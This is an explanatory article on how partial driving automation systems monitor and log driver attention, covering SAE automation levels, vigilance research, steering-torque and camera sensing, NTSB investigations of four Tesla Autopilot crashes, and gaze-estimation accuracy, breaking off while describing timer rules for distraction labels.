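# Driver monitoring and attention logging in supervised driving automation

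## What a supervising driver must do, and what a car can measure of it

Partial driving automation both steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. All of these systems miss some hazards, so their safety depends on the driver, and carmakers have added sensors that estimate whether the driver is paying attention. Most use a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel, a small camera aimed at the driver's face, or both. Driver monitoring uses these sensors to warn an inattentive driver immediately. Attention logging stores some of the sensor data for later use, usually after a crash. Investigators, regulators and courts use the logs as evidence of what the driver was doing, and the same method could in principle be applied to people who supervise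 automated weapons. How much the logs can establish depends on what supervision involves and how much of it the sensors can record.

### Who watches the road at each level

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road* (2021) defines six levels. A Level 0 car has no sustained automation, though it may give warnings or brake in an emergency. Level 1 features handle either steering or speed. Level 2 features, which SAE calls partial driving automation, handle both. Systems at Level 3 and above do all of the driving while they are on. A Level 3 system can request that the human take over. A Level 4 system never needs the human to take over but works only in limited conditions, and a Level 5 system doesn't have those limits.

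The job of watching the road passes from the human to the machine at Level 3. Up to Level 2, according to the SAE chart in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving even with feet off the pedals and no hand on the wheel, and must supervise constantly. A Level 3 system must issue a "request to intervene", which SAE's *Automated driving*, an older summary of the levels, defines as a notice to begin or resume driving promptly. A Level 2 system is not required to issue one. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, stresses this limit and cites the SAE standard's statement that there are events a Level 2 system cannot recognise. The software cannot warn the driver about an event it has not recognised, so the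 driver has to notice the failure unaided.

SAE attaches the level to whichever feature is in use, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. It also defines the driver's "role" as what the driver is expected to do. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. An investigator who learns only that a car was at Level 2 therefore knows what the driver should have been doing, but not what the driver did.

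### Look, notice, understand, act

Suppose a car has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night, and another approaches it at 70 mph under partial automation. The supervising driver has to look at the road, notice the stopped car, understand that the automation will not deal with it, and brake or steer. Supervisory engagement means doing the first three and being ready to do the fourth.

Understanding is the step that people most easily overlook. A driver can see the stopped car and still wait for the automation to brake. The NTSB found that adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E did not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and that the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver who did not know about this limit had no particular reason to step in early. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres every second, so a driver who waits two seconds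 to see what the system will do travels more than 60 metres in that time.

### Why people do this badly

The systematic study of sustained watching began in the Second World War. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips as their flights went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

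In Mackworth's test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step each second. Occasionally (12 times in 20 minutes, by Shalev's account) it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. The National Academies put the fall in detection accuracy at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. A break restored performance to its starting level. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, which is shorter than many motorway drives, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

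Mackworth also tried to motivate people. One group waited for telephone instructions while watching, and after an hour got a single call urging them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply. Another group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and they were warned to expect more signals at that point. This made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, attributes the telephone result to the interruption and reports that exhortation alone did nothing. If that is right, an alert in a car may help for a while because it interrupts the driver, and telling drivers how much is at stake may not help at all.

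Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between an observer's internal response to a signal and the response to the background, in units of standard deviation:

d′ = (mean response to signal − mean response to background) / standard deviation

The criterion is how strong the response must be before the observer reports a signal. Detections drop if sensitivity (d′) falls or the criterion rises. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a rising criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* traces that conflict through the following decades. It also gives weight to a third possibility, that the observer stops attending altogether for stretches of a watch, by looking away or daydreaming.

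A car's sensors can detect some of these explanations much better than others. A camera can show that a driver has looked away, but it gets much the same image from an attentive driver, one who is daydreaming while staring ahead, and one who has seen a dark shape and wants to be surer before braking.

Mackworth's observers worked without automation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor an automated routine that sometimes fails. Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while the routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at a high or low level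 for some people and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. This is the classic demonstration of automation complacency, in which people who have come to rely on an automated system monitor it less.

When monitoring the automation was their only task, however, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people did it very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later research, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A Level 2 driver is supposed to have only one task, but the automation frees the driver's hands and eyes, and a phone or navigation screen provides a competing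 task.

The single-task result conflicts slightly with Mackworth's, since his observers had only the clock to watch and still missed more signals as time went on. A skipped step on a bare dial is faint and brief, and the National Academies report that detection declines less over time when signals are stronger and longer, which may explain the difference. Signals are also harder to catch when they are rare and when nobody can predict where or when they will appear. The hazards that a good Level 2 system misses are both rare and unpredictable, and each improvement to the system makes them rarer. Neither experiment put anyone in a car, so the size of the effect on the road can't be determined from them, but they do make it unsafe to assume that drivers were supervising just because it was their job.

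### What a car can sense at each step

No sensor measures supervisory engagement itself. Cars measure proxies, things that stand in for it.

| Step | What a car can measure | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look | Head position and eye direction, from a driver-facing camera | Whether the eyes are on the road or on an object in front of it |
| Notice | Nothing directly; a shift of gaze or a touch of the brake may follow | Whether a driver who faced the hazard registered it |
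| Understand | Nothing | Whether the driver knew what the automation was doing and would fail to do |
| Act | Steering torque, pedal use, responses to alerts, takeovers | Why the driver acted, or why not |

Steering torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel, shows that a hand is probably there, but the NTSB has objected for years to carmakers who infer engagement from that alone. The car can also time how long the driver takes to look up or grip the wheel after a warning. This adds some information, but a driver can glance up, silence the chime and go back to a phone, so a response shows that the driver noticed the warning, not necessarily the traffic.

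Takeovers are the best evidence, since a driver who brakes for a hazard before any warning has almost certainly gone through all four steps. But they are rare, and on an uneventful road a perfect supervisor and a driver whose mind is elsewhere can both do nothing for an hour. Logs also may not show whether the driver or the system switched the automation off. One of Ford's data programmes, for example, recorded changes of driving mode without distinguishing the driver's from the system's.

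In an experiment, a researcher can stop the simulation and ask people what they think the automation is about to do. That isn't possible on a motorway, so anyone assessing a driver's understanding has to infer it from gaze and action. This inference is weakest when the driver looked at the road and did nothing.

### Signal, label and record

People often confuse the raw signal, the attention label and the record. The raw signal is what a sensor measures, such as a camera image or a torque reading. The attention label is what software concludes from that signal, such as "attentive" or "distracted". The record is whatever part of the signal or label the car keeps and someone can retrieve later.

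Turning a sensor signal into a label discards information. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, for example, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 people in a simulator of a Level 3 car, with eye-tracking glasses that took 50 gaze samples a second. They first divided the view into ten areas, much as carmakers divide a cabin into gaze zones, the predefined areas to which software assigns a driver's gaze. They then pooled these areas into broader categories, counting the road, the landscape on either side and a band of lights all as windshield. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing attention to the outside world with attention to a tablet, but the pooled figures don't distinguish a driver who gazes at the fields from one who watches the vehicle ahead.

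Carmakers' software adds rules about time, such as how long an off-road glance (a period of looking away from the road ahead) may last before the label changes. Different rules can therefore give different labels to the same eye movements. Before a fatal crash in San Antonio in 2024, the gaze data in a Ford showed the driver looking mostly at the centre screen, but the label stored with the data was "attentive". If the car had kept only the label, its records would have indicated to the NTSB that the driver was attentive.

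### Alerting now, informing later

Live monitoring helps get the driver's eyes back on the road. It needs only the last few seconds of signal, which it can then discard. Logging keeps a record for someone to review later, so it needs storage, a clock and a rule for what to save. A car can do either one well and the other badly. Ford's driver-facing camera, for instance, monitored the driver whenever partial automation was on, but its module saved data only around a trigger such as an airbag activation or sudden braking. Without a trigger, the module would keep no record of how well or badly the driver had supervised, even after hours of driving.

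The data a car saves can end up in any of three places. The best known is the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and the force of the impact. In the Fords that the NTSB examined, it was inside the airbag control module and was triggered by an abrupt change in acceleration. Nearly every new car in the United States has one (99.5 percent of the 2021 model year, by the federal regulator's estimate). It is the easiest of the three records for outsiders to obtain, and in San Antonio the local police retrieved the data themselves. But it contains the least about supervision, and federal rules do not require it to store anything about partial automation.

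Other modules in the car hold more detailed data. The driver-facing camera's computer may store gaze zones, attention labels and perhaps an image of the driver, and the computer that runs the automation may store what its sensors detected ahead. In the United States, carmakers choose whether to keep any of this data, for how many seconds and in what format. Reading it can require the manufacturer's own tools, and a module can fail to save data from a crash.

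Telematics is data that the car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. It can cover minutes or whole trips, so it may show how a driver behaved long before the final seconds before a crash, and a copy on a distant server survives the wreck. But it leaves out detail. One programme may sample once a second, while another transmits only when a value changes, such as when an alert switches on. The data may also record that the driver was looking "off-road" without recording where. Coverage depends on the owner's consent, the wireless connection and whether the manufacturer enrolled that car. The manufacturer holds the data, so investigators have to ask for it.

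## Steering torque and the Tesla Autopilot crashes of 2016 to 2019

In its early years, Tesla's Autopilot used the force drivers put on the steering wheel to judge whether they were supervising. The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes from 2016 to 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the driver neither braked nor steered to avoid the collision. Three of the drivers died, so investigators relied heavily on the cars' data, which included when the system had detected a hand on the wheel.

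### From a twist to "hands on"

Cars with power steering already have a torque sensor, because the amount of assistance depends on how hard the driver turns the wheel. A common design puts a thin steel bar in the steering column. When the driver turns the wheel and the tyres resist, the bar twists slightly, and a sensor measures the angle:

torque = stiffness of the bar × angle of twist

Hollmer and Fischer (2023) point out in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* that carmakers can reuse the steering torque sensor to detect hands at little cost. While the automation steers, an untouched wheel turns with the column and the sensor's torsion bar barely twists. A hand on the rim drags or pulls on the wheel, and the bar twists more. Software compares the reading with a threshold high enough to ignore bumps in the road and the wheel's inertia. Anything above the threshold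 counts as "hands on". When the reading falls below it, a timer starts, and if the timer reaches a set limit, the car displays a warning.

The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes Tesla's version of this logic, as the company explained it to investigators after a crash in Culver City, California. On a divided highway above 45 mph, the first visual warning came after three minutes without detected torque if the Tesla was following another vehicle, and after two minutes if it was not. Between 8 and 25 mph, the first warning came after ten minutes. A chime sounded 15 seconds after the visual warning, a second 10 seconds later, and a third 5 seconds after that, when the car began slowing to a stop. Any detected torque cancelled the warnings and reset the timer. A driver following another car at highway speed could therefore avoid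 every warning by tugging the wheel for one second in every three minutes, or about 0.6 percent of the time.

### Errors in both directions

Hollmer and Fischer write that torque systems often report "hands off" when the driver is holding the wheel but not using much force to steer. A driver has little reason to use force while the automation is steering.

The torque also depends on where the hand rests on the rim. Suppose a relaxed hand puts 5 newtons of weight on the rim of a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres. At three o'clock it produces 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 newton-metres of torque. At six o'clock the same weight pulls straight down from the centre of the wheel and produces none. Two hands resting with equal weight at nine and three o'clock produce opposite torques that cancel out, so a torque sensor can fail to detect a driver who is using the recommended grip.

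The opposite error, counting a distracted driver as engaged, is more dangerous. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the weight of a hand on the wheel was enough to register on the Autopilot of 2016. A driver could hang one hand on the side of the wheel and read a phone held in the other, and the system would count the driver as engaged.

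Capacitive sensors solve part of this problem by detecting touch instead of force. In the design that Hollmer and Fischer built, a conductive mat wrapped around the core of the steering wheel forms part of an electrical circuit that oscillates at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(L(C₁ + C₂)))

where L is the inductance of a coil, C₁ a fixed capacitance and C₂ the capacitance of the mat. A hand near the mat raises C₂, so the frequency drops, and a small neural network classifies the change as a touch or a release. The prototype recognised every one-handed and two-handed grip. It recognised light touches less reliably, and never detected two fingers on the inside of the rim, where a seam keeps them further from the mat. With two fingers elsewhere on the wheel it took 108 to 294 milliseconds to register a touch and 30 to 60 to register a release. An earlier torque-based system that the paper cites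 needed a few seconds to notice that the driver had let go.

Capacitive sensing would therefore give a much better record of whether a driver's hands were on the wheel, though it would not show where the driver was looking. None of the NTSB's accounts of the four Tesla crashes mentions a capacitive reading, so "hands on" and "hands off" in those accounts mean steering torque above or below a threshold.

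### Williston, May 2016

On a divided highway near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. Autopilot was not designed to identify crossing traffic and did not detect the truck, so the car did not brake or give a collision warning.

The car had no conventional event data recorder, but it continuously wrote data to a memory card. Tesla gave investigators 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected torque seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest period between warnings without detected torque was almost six minutes.

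The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six of those warnings went on to the first chime, and none reached the second. Because torque on the wheel cancelled a warning, the driver probably touched the wheel on those seven occasions in response to the warnings, and he held it for less than four seconds on average. The log is good evidence that he responded to warnings, but it does not record whether he also looked up.

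It can't show that he was inattentive for the other 36 minutes either. The evidence that he was inattentive at the end is mostly that he did not brake or steer, although both drivers could see far enough to have had time to prevent the crash. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that he was not attending to the driving task but could not determine why. Examinations of his phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both devices were damaged.

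The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and said Autopilot's design had contributed by permitting "prolonged disengagement from the driving task". Above 45 mph, this car took one to five minutes to give its first hands-off warning. At lower speeds, it gave none unless it was cornering hard enough. A United Nations regulation that the NTSB cited for comparison would require a warning after 15 seconds.

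Tesla shortened the intervals in September 2016 and added a lockout, which disabled the steering feature for a driver who received three warnings.

### Culver City, January 2018

The Culver City driver survived, so investigators could compare his account with the log. He was in a carpool lane behind a larger vehicle, which moved to the right and revealed a fire truck parked across the lane. Autopilot detected nothing ahead and accelerated from about 21 mph towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The collision warning came half a second before impact, and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph.

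Autopilot had been on continuously for the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the system detected torque for 51 seconds of that time, or about 6 percent, and detected none in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The car displayed four visual warnings, one of which was followed by a chime, but none came near the end. The car had slowed to below 25 mph in traffic, and at that speed the system allowed ten minutes without detected torque before a warning, instead of three. The absence of a final warning therefore reflects Tesla's timing rule and is not evidence that the driver was attentive.

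The driver told investigators that he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with his hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. He said that when using Autopilot he would lightly touch the bottom of the wheel. A hand's weight produces no torque in that position, so his account is compatible with the log. The log is also compatible with the account of a witness in the next lane, who said that he appeared to be looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. The driver denied using his phone. Records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he had been handling the phone or using an app.

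The driver's account was not entirely reliable, since he remembered setting the cruising speed to 65 mph when the data showed 80. But the torque record cannot show whether he was holding the wheel. Even so, a chart in the NTSB's brief labels the time without detected torque as time when he "had hands off steering wheel", and the brief treats the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds as a sign of overreliance. The brief's other evidence is stronger. He did not brake or steer, he said that he never saw the fire truck, and he had told a police officer that the car's radio had distracted him. These facts make inattention very likely even if his hand was on the wheel throughout.

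### Mountain View, March 2018

Walter Huang was driving a Model X on a motorway in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between his lane and an exit. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and he died of his injuries. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the car began steering left about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before impact, and Autopilot detected no driver torque on the steering wheel from then until the crash.

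Six seconds without steering torque means more here than it usually would, because the car was leaving its lane and a supervising driver would have steered back. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that, in data from earlier trips, Huang had corrected the car after Autopilot steered towards the same area. He knew about this fault and could deal with it when he noticed it, so the most natural explanation for his doing nothing this time is that he did not notice.

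The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the driver's lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application". ABC7 News reports that investigators found he had a game open on his phone. A torque sensor could not have detected whether he was distracted by it.

The rest of the final minute is a bigger problem for using torque as evidence of attention. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as relayed in TechYes' *Tesla autopilot fatal crash ntsb report*, the system detected Huang's hands on three separate occasions, for a total of 34 of the last 60 seconds. It detected nothing in the last six seconds, so it must have detected his hands for about 63 percent of the 54 seconds before them. By this measure, Huang was far more engaged than the drivers in Williston and Culver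 City. If he was playing the game during that minute, the torque readings did not show it.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck pulled out across a Florida highway, and a Model 3 going 69 mph went under its trailer, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again blames the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also criticises Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for.

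The torque evidence is very weak. According to preliminary findings reported by Claims Journal (2019), the driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the system did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds before impact. No version of Tesla's timer would have produced a warning in that time. Even the tighter rule that Green Car Reports described after this crash required a small torque only every 20 to 25 seconds. An attentive driver on a straight road could easily go eight seconds without applying enough torque for the system to detect.

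Some press coverage did not make this distinction. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, wrote that the driver's hands "weren't on the steering wheel", but the missing signal did not establish that. The better evidence of inattention is that the driver took no action to avoid the truck. Ten seconds of Autopilot use could not by themselves establish overreliance, which is a claim about a driver's habits.

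### Why torque is a poor surrogate

After Williston, the NTSB concluded that steering torque is "a poor surrogate means" of measuring how engaged a driver is. It reasoned that driving is mainly a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, the traffic or what the automation is doing. It also found that how Autopilot monitored and responded to the driver's use of the wheel did not effectively keep drivers engaged. Tesla could partly fix this by shortening the timer, but steering torque would still be a poor measure of engagement, because a driver who touches the wheel more often is not necessarily looking at the road more often.

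A worked example shows how weak the evidence can be. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a driver is attentive 80 percent of the time, and that the system detects torque in 40 percent of attentive seconds and 30 percent of inattentive ones. Then, for a second picked at random in which the system detected torque,

P(attentive | torque) = (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 84%

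Detecting torque raises the probability that the driver was attentive only from 80 to 84 percent. The absence of torque is equally uninformative:

P(attentive | no torque) = (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.48 / 0.62 ≈ 77%

How much a torque detection raises the probability of attention depends on the ratio between the two detection rates, here 40 to 30. If torque appeared in only 4 percent of inattentive seconds, detecting it would raise the probability to 98 percent. More frequent warnings could easily lower the ratio, since they prompt everyone to touch the wheel. If torque then appeared in 80 percent of attentive seconds and 75 percent of inattentive ones, detecting it would raise the probability only to 81 percent. Warnings that help a distracted driver can therefore make the log less useful as evidence of attention.

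A long record of torque doesn't make up for a weak signal, because a hand that is hanging on the wheel in one second is usually still there in the next. Ten seconds of torque in a row would raise the probability from 80 to almost 99 percent if each second were independent evidence, but the ten readings are closer to a single observation. This also makes the totals from the four crashes hard to interpret. Twenty-five seconds of torque in 37 minutes looks like strong evidence of inattention, but how strong it is depends on how often attentive Autopilot drivers registered torque, and the crash logs don't contain that figure.

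In a 2025 study of ordinary trips, cited in the NTSB's 2026 report on two Ford crashes, drivers using hands-required partial automation with torque monitoring received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph, that is about one every three minutes. A gap in detected steering torque long enough to trigger a warning is evidently common and does not by itself indicate that a crash is coming.

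### Recommendation H-17-42

In September 2017 the NTSB issued Safety Recommendation H-17-42. It asked manufacturers to find more effective ways to sense how engaged the driver is, and to alert the driver when engagement is lacking. It did not specify a camera or any other sensor. The agency sent it to six companies that sold cars with Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. All six had at least one model that relied on steering torque, including the Audi A7 and the Volvo XC60, so this was a criticism of common industry practice and not just of Tesla. (The same investigation also led to calls for rules on what cars must record.)

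By August 2019 every company except Tesla had replied, explaining its current system and what it was doing to reduce misuse. The NTSB had classified those five responses as acceptable, but the recommendation stayed open for all six companies. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that Tesla had sent no formal correspondence to the officials who track recommendations, and that most recipients reply within the prescribed 90 days. The Drive also reported that only Tesla had not responded.

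The NTSB could do little about this because it can only recommend changes. In October 2021 its chair wrote to Tesla again, complaining that the company was running tests on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes, as PBS reported. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still calls steering-wheel monitoring, the predominant method in the cars the agency investigated, "inadequate". It lists H-17-42 without marking it closed, though it gives closing dates for several other recommendations.

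### Tesla's defence

In May 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Tesla had rejected eye tracking and other sensors partly because of their cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter: "This is false. Eyetracking rejected for being ineffective, not for cost." Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018) reproduces the tweet, in which Musk also called Tesla the safest car on the road, about four times better than average. In a statement to the newspaper, quoted on the forum Tesla Motors Club (2018), Tesla said that it had "explored many technologies", had chosen a torque sensor with visual and audio alerts, and would keep evaluating new technologies.

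Musk's tweet included no test results, and his safety figure was for Tesla cars in general, so it has no bearing on eye tracking. Other manufacturers had evidently reached a different view. The NTSB noted in 2017 that Toyota was already using eye tracking in Lexus cars, and that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 had an infrared camera on the steering column to follow the driver's head.

Later evidence partly supports Musk's objection to eye tracking. The NTSB found that a camera-based system had not effectively dealt with distraction in the two Ford crashes of 2024. But Tesla was choosing between imperfect sensors, and a torque sensor doesn't measure gaze at all. Musk's objection would favour using torque alone only if eye tracking were too unreliable to add anything. That is hard to believe, since Tesla later began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers.

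Tesla also defended Autopilot's overall record in response to the Culver City findings, telling Fortune (2019) that after billions of miles of use, drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". That comparison is difficult to interpret because Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, where there are generally fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Even a fair comparison would measure the car, the automation and the driver together, so Autopilot could have been safer than manual driving on average and still less safe than the same system with better monitoring.

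Tesla's statement to Fortune added that the monitoring system repeatedly reminded drivers to stay attentive and blocked the use of Autopilot "when warnings are ignored". But the drivers in Williston and Culver City responded to their warnings, at least enough that every warning ended before the car began to slow down. The Culver City driver received four visual warnings in his last stretch of Autopilot use, more than a year after Tesla had introduced its three-warning lockout, and Autopilot was still on when he crashed. Presumably the lockout counted only warnings that had reached a later stage, so it could stop a driver who was asleep or unwilling to respond, but not one who touched the wheel when prompted and then went back to eating breakfast.

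Musk and the NTSB largely agreed on the underlying problem. In a call with analysts in early May 2018, quoted on Tesla Motors Club, Musk said that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users and that the issue was "more one of complacency". If he was right, the drivers most at risk also had the most practice at satisfying the torque sensor.

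## How driver-facing cameras judge attention in Super Cruise and openpilot

A hands-free driving system can't use steering torque to check whether drivers are paying attention. General Motors therefore used a camera for Super Cruise, an early hands-free Level 2 system that works only on limited-access highways the company has mapped. In the 2018 Cadillac CT6, this camera is infrared. openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, also uses a camera, in a device that owners fit to the windscreen themselves. comma.ai publishes its code, so outsiders can trace how openpilot gets from an image to a warning, which they can't do with Super Cruise. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai likens openpilot's camera monitoring to Super Cruise's and its "hands on wheel" detector to that of Tesla's Autopilot.

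AAA, the American motoring organisation, compared cameras with steering sensors on real highways. Its drivers took their hands off the wheel and either looked down with their heads facing forward or faced away from the road. According to Autoblog (2022), the camera-based systems in a Cadillac and a Subaru alerted drivers in under 10 seconds on average, while the steering-based systems in a Hyundai and a Tesla took nearly a minute. AAA (2022) found the cameras significantly more effective in all lighting conditions.

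The test somewhat favoured the steering-based systems because their timers could start as soon as there were no hands on the wheel. A driver with one hand hanging from the rim might never have triggered them. But the camera result is less impressive than it sounds, since a car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds.

### From an image to a gaze direction

An infrared lamp lights the driver's face without dazzling the driver, so the camera can work in the dark. Software searches each image for a face. If it finds one, it estimates the head pose as three angles: pitch (nodding), yaw (turning) and roll (tilting). It also measures how far apart the eyelids are and estimates gaze direction from the eyes and head together. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) used a camera behind the steering wheel of a driving simulator that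 took 60 images a second. The system drew its conclusions about the driver only from the logged head angles, the eye opening in millimetres, and a horizontal and a vertical gaze angle.

The camera can't find the driver's face if something blocks its view. A hand at the top of the steering wheel can cover a camera mounted behind the wheel. The owner's manual for the Smart #1, reproduced by ManualsLib, warns that the car does not monitor the face of a driver who sits low or sets the wheel high. The manual also lists strong light, masks and sunglasses as problems.

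Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, specifies which of these conditions a system must handle to earn points. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the camera to work from 1 lux (near darkness) to 100,000 lux (full sunlight), and when the driver has a face mask or a long beard. The camera is allowed to fail when the driver wears a hat or heavy eyelash makeup, has a fringe over the eyes, or keeps a hand at twelve o'clock on the wheel, provided that the car informs the driver within ten seconds.

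The protocol's requirements for sunglasses depend on how much of the camera's own infrared light the lenses transmit. Lenses that look black may be nearly clear in infrared. A system has to work through lenses that transmit more than 70 percent of that light, but it may stop working and inform the driver if they transmit less than 15 percent.

Eye opening differs from person to person, and the protocol requires systems to handle openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It treats eyes closed for one to two seconds as a microsleep and for three seconds or more as sleep. Mazda's *How to Use the Driver Monitoring (DM)* says drowsiness detection may not operate normally if the driver is squinting, laughing or looking down. Presumably a lowered eyelid looks much the same on camera whether the driver is dozing or reading a message.

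Head pose is easier to measure than gaze because a head is a much bigger target than an eye. Engineers distinguish "owl" glances, in which the head turns, from "lizard" glances, in which only the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head misses lizard glances. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), which summarises a 2023 study of everyday driving, reports that drivers typically used lizard glances when they looked away for a long time. Seeing Machines supplies camera monitoring, so it has an interest in concluding that carmakers need good eye tracking, but AAA's first scenario, looking down with the head forward, is a lizard glance.

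A car can also lose eye tracking partway through a trip and continue with head tracking alone, which Euro NCAP calls a "degraded" system. A driver who faces forward while reading a phone could then appear attentive throughout to anyone reading the data later, so the log would need to include which measurements were available at the time.

Moving the driver-facing camera changes the images that the monitoring model receives. When comma.ai released a new device with the camera in a different position, the company began adding footage from that device to the model's training data, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*.

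### How far off the estimate can be

Researchers usually state gaze error as the angle between the estimated and true gaze directions. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors of 4.06° and 4.23° on two standard sets of face images and 10.52° on a third, none of which came from driving. The paper's method outperformed every method it was compared with.

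Simple geometry turns these angles into distances:

sideways error = distance to the object × tan(angular error)

An error of 4.06° is about 5 centimetres on a dashboard 75 centimetres from the eyes, and about 3.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres, roughly the width of a lane. An error of 10.52° is about 14 centimetres on the dashboard and 9.3 metres at 50 metres. Estimates with the smaller error are easily good enough to tell the windscreen from the passenger footwell, but they can't reliably show which of two neighbouring cars a driver is looking at, or separate the road from a phone held just below the driver's view of it. Since these errors are averages, many individual estimates are worse.

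Results from real roads are consistent with this. Cao and colleagues also tried to identify what the driver was looking at by matching the gaze to objects in a forward-facing video. Their system identified the right target 96 percent of the time in the laboratory. Even with separate calibration for each recording, its accuracy on real driving was 80 percent for objects that matter to driving, such as vehicles and pedestrians, and 86 percent for the road itself.

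In *SGAP-Gaze*, Sharma and Chakraborty (2026) measured how far the estimated point of gaze fell from the true one in the forward image. Their average error was about 6 percent of the image's diagonal on the same real-road recordings, and 6.6 percent (96 pixels out of roughly 1,470) on their own recordings of 35 professional drivers in Kanpur, India. They list glare, poor light and reflections from sunglasses among the difficulties of collecting data in real cars. These research models use ordinary cameras, so a production system with infrared lighting may well do better, but the lane-width problem would remain even if it halved the error.

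Gaze zones reduce the effect of such errors, because the software only has to identify the area the driver is looking at, not the exact point. Sharma and Chakraborty note that researchers use zones widely because they are simple, although they give only a coarse picture. Errors then matter mostly near the borders between zones, such as where a mirror, which is relevant to driving, is close to the central screen, which mostly isn't. Seeing Machines estimates that a system unable to tell relevant from irrelevant areas would almost triple its alerts for repeated short glances, because it would also warn drivers who were checking their mirrors.

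### Three rules for turning gaze into a label

Suppose the software has decided, for every frame, whether the driver's gaze is on or off the road. It still needs a rule about time, since an attentive driver looks away often. The simplest is a timer on a single glance:

```
away = 0
for each frame lasting dt seconds:
    if gaze is off the road:  away = away + dt
    otherwise:                away = 0
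    if away ≥ T:              label = "distracted"
```

Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer set the warning time T between 3 and 4 seconds, while Ford's BlueCruise used 5. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows the warning to deviate from the declared time by 0.2 seconds. For long looks at a mirror or the instruments, the protocol awards points only for making emergency braking or lane support more sensitive, not for a warning.

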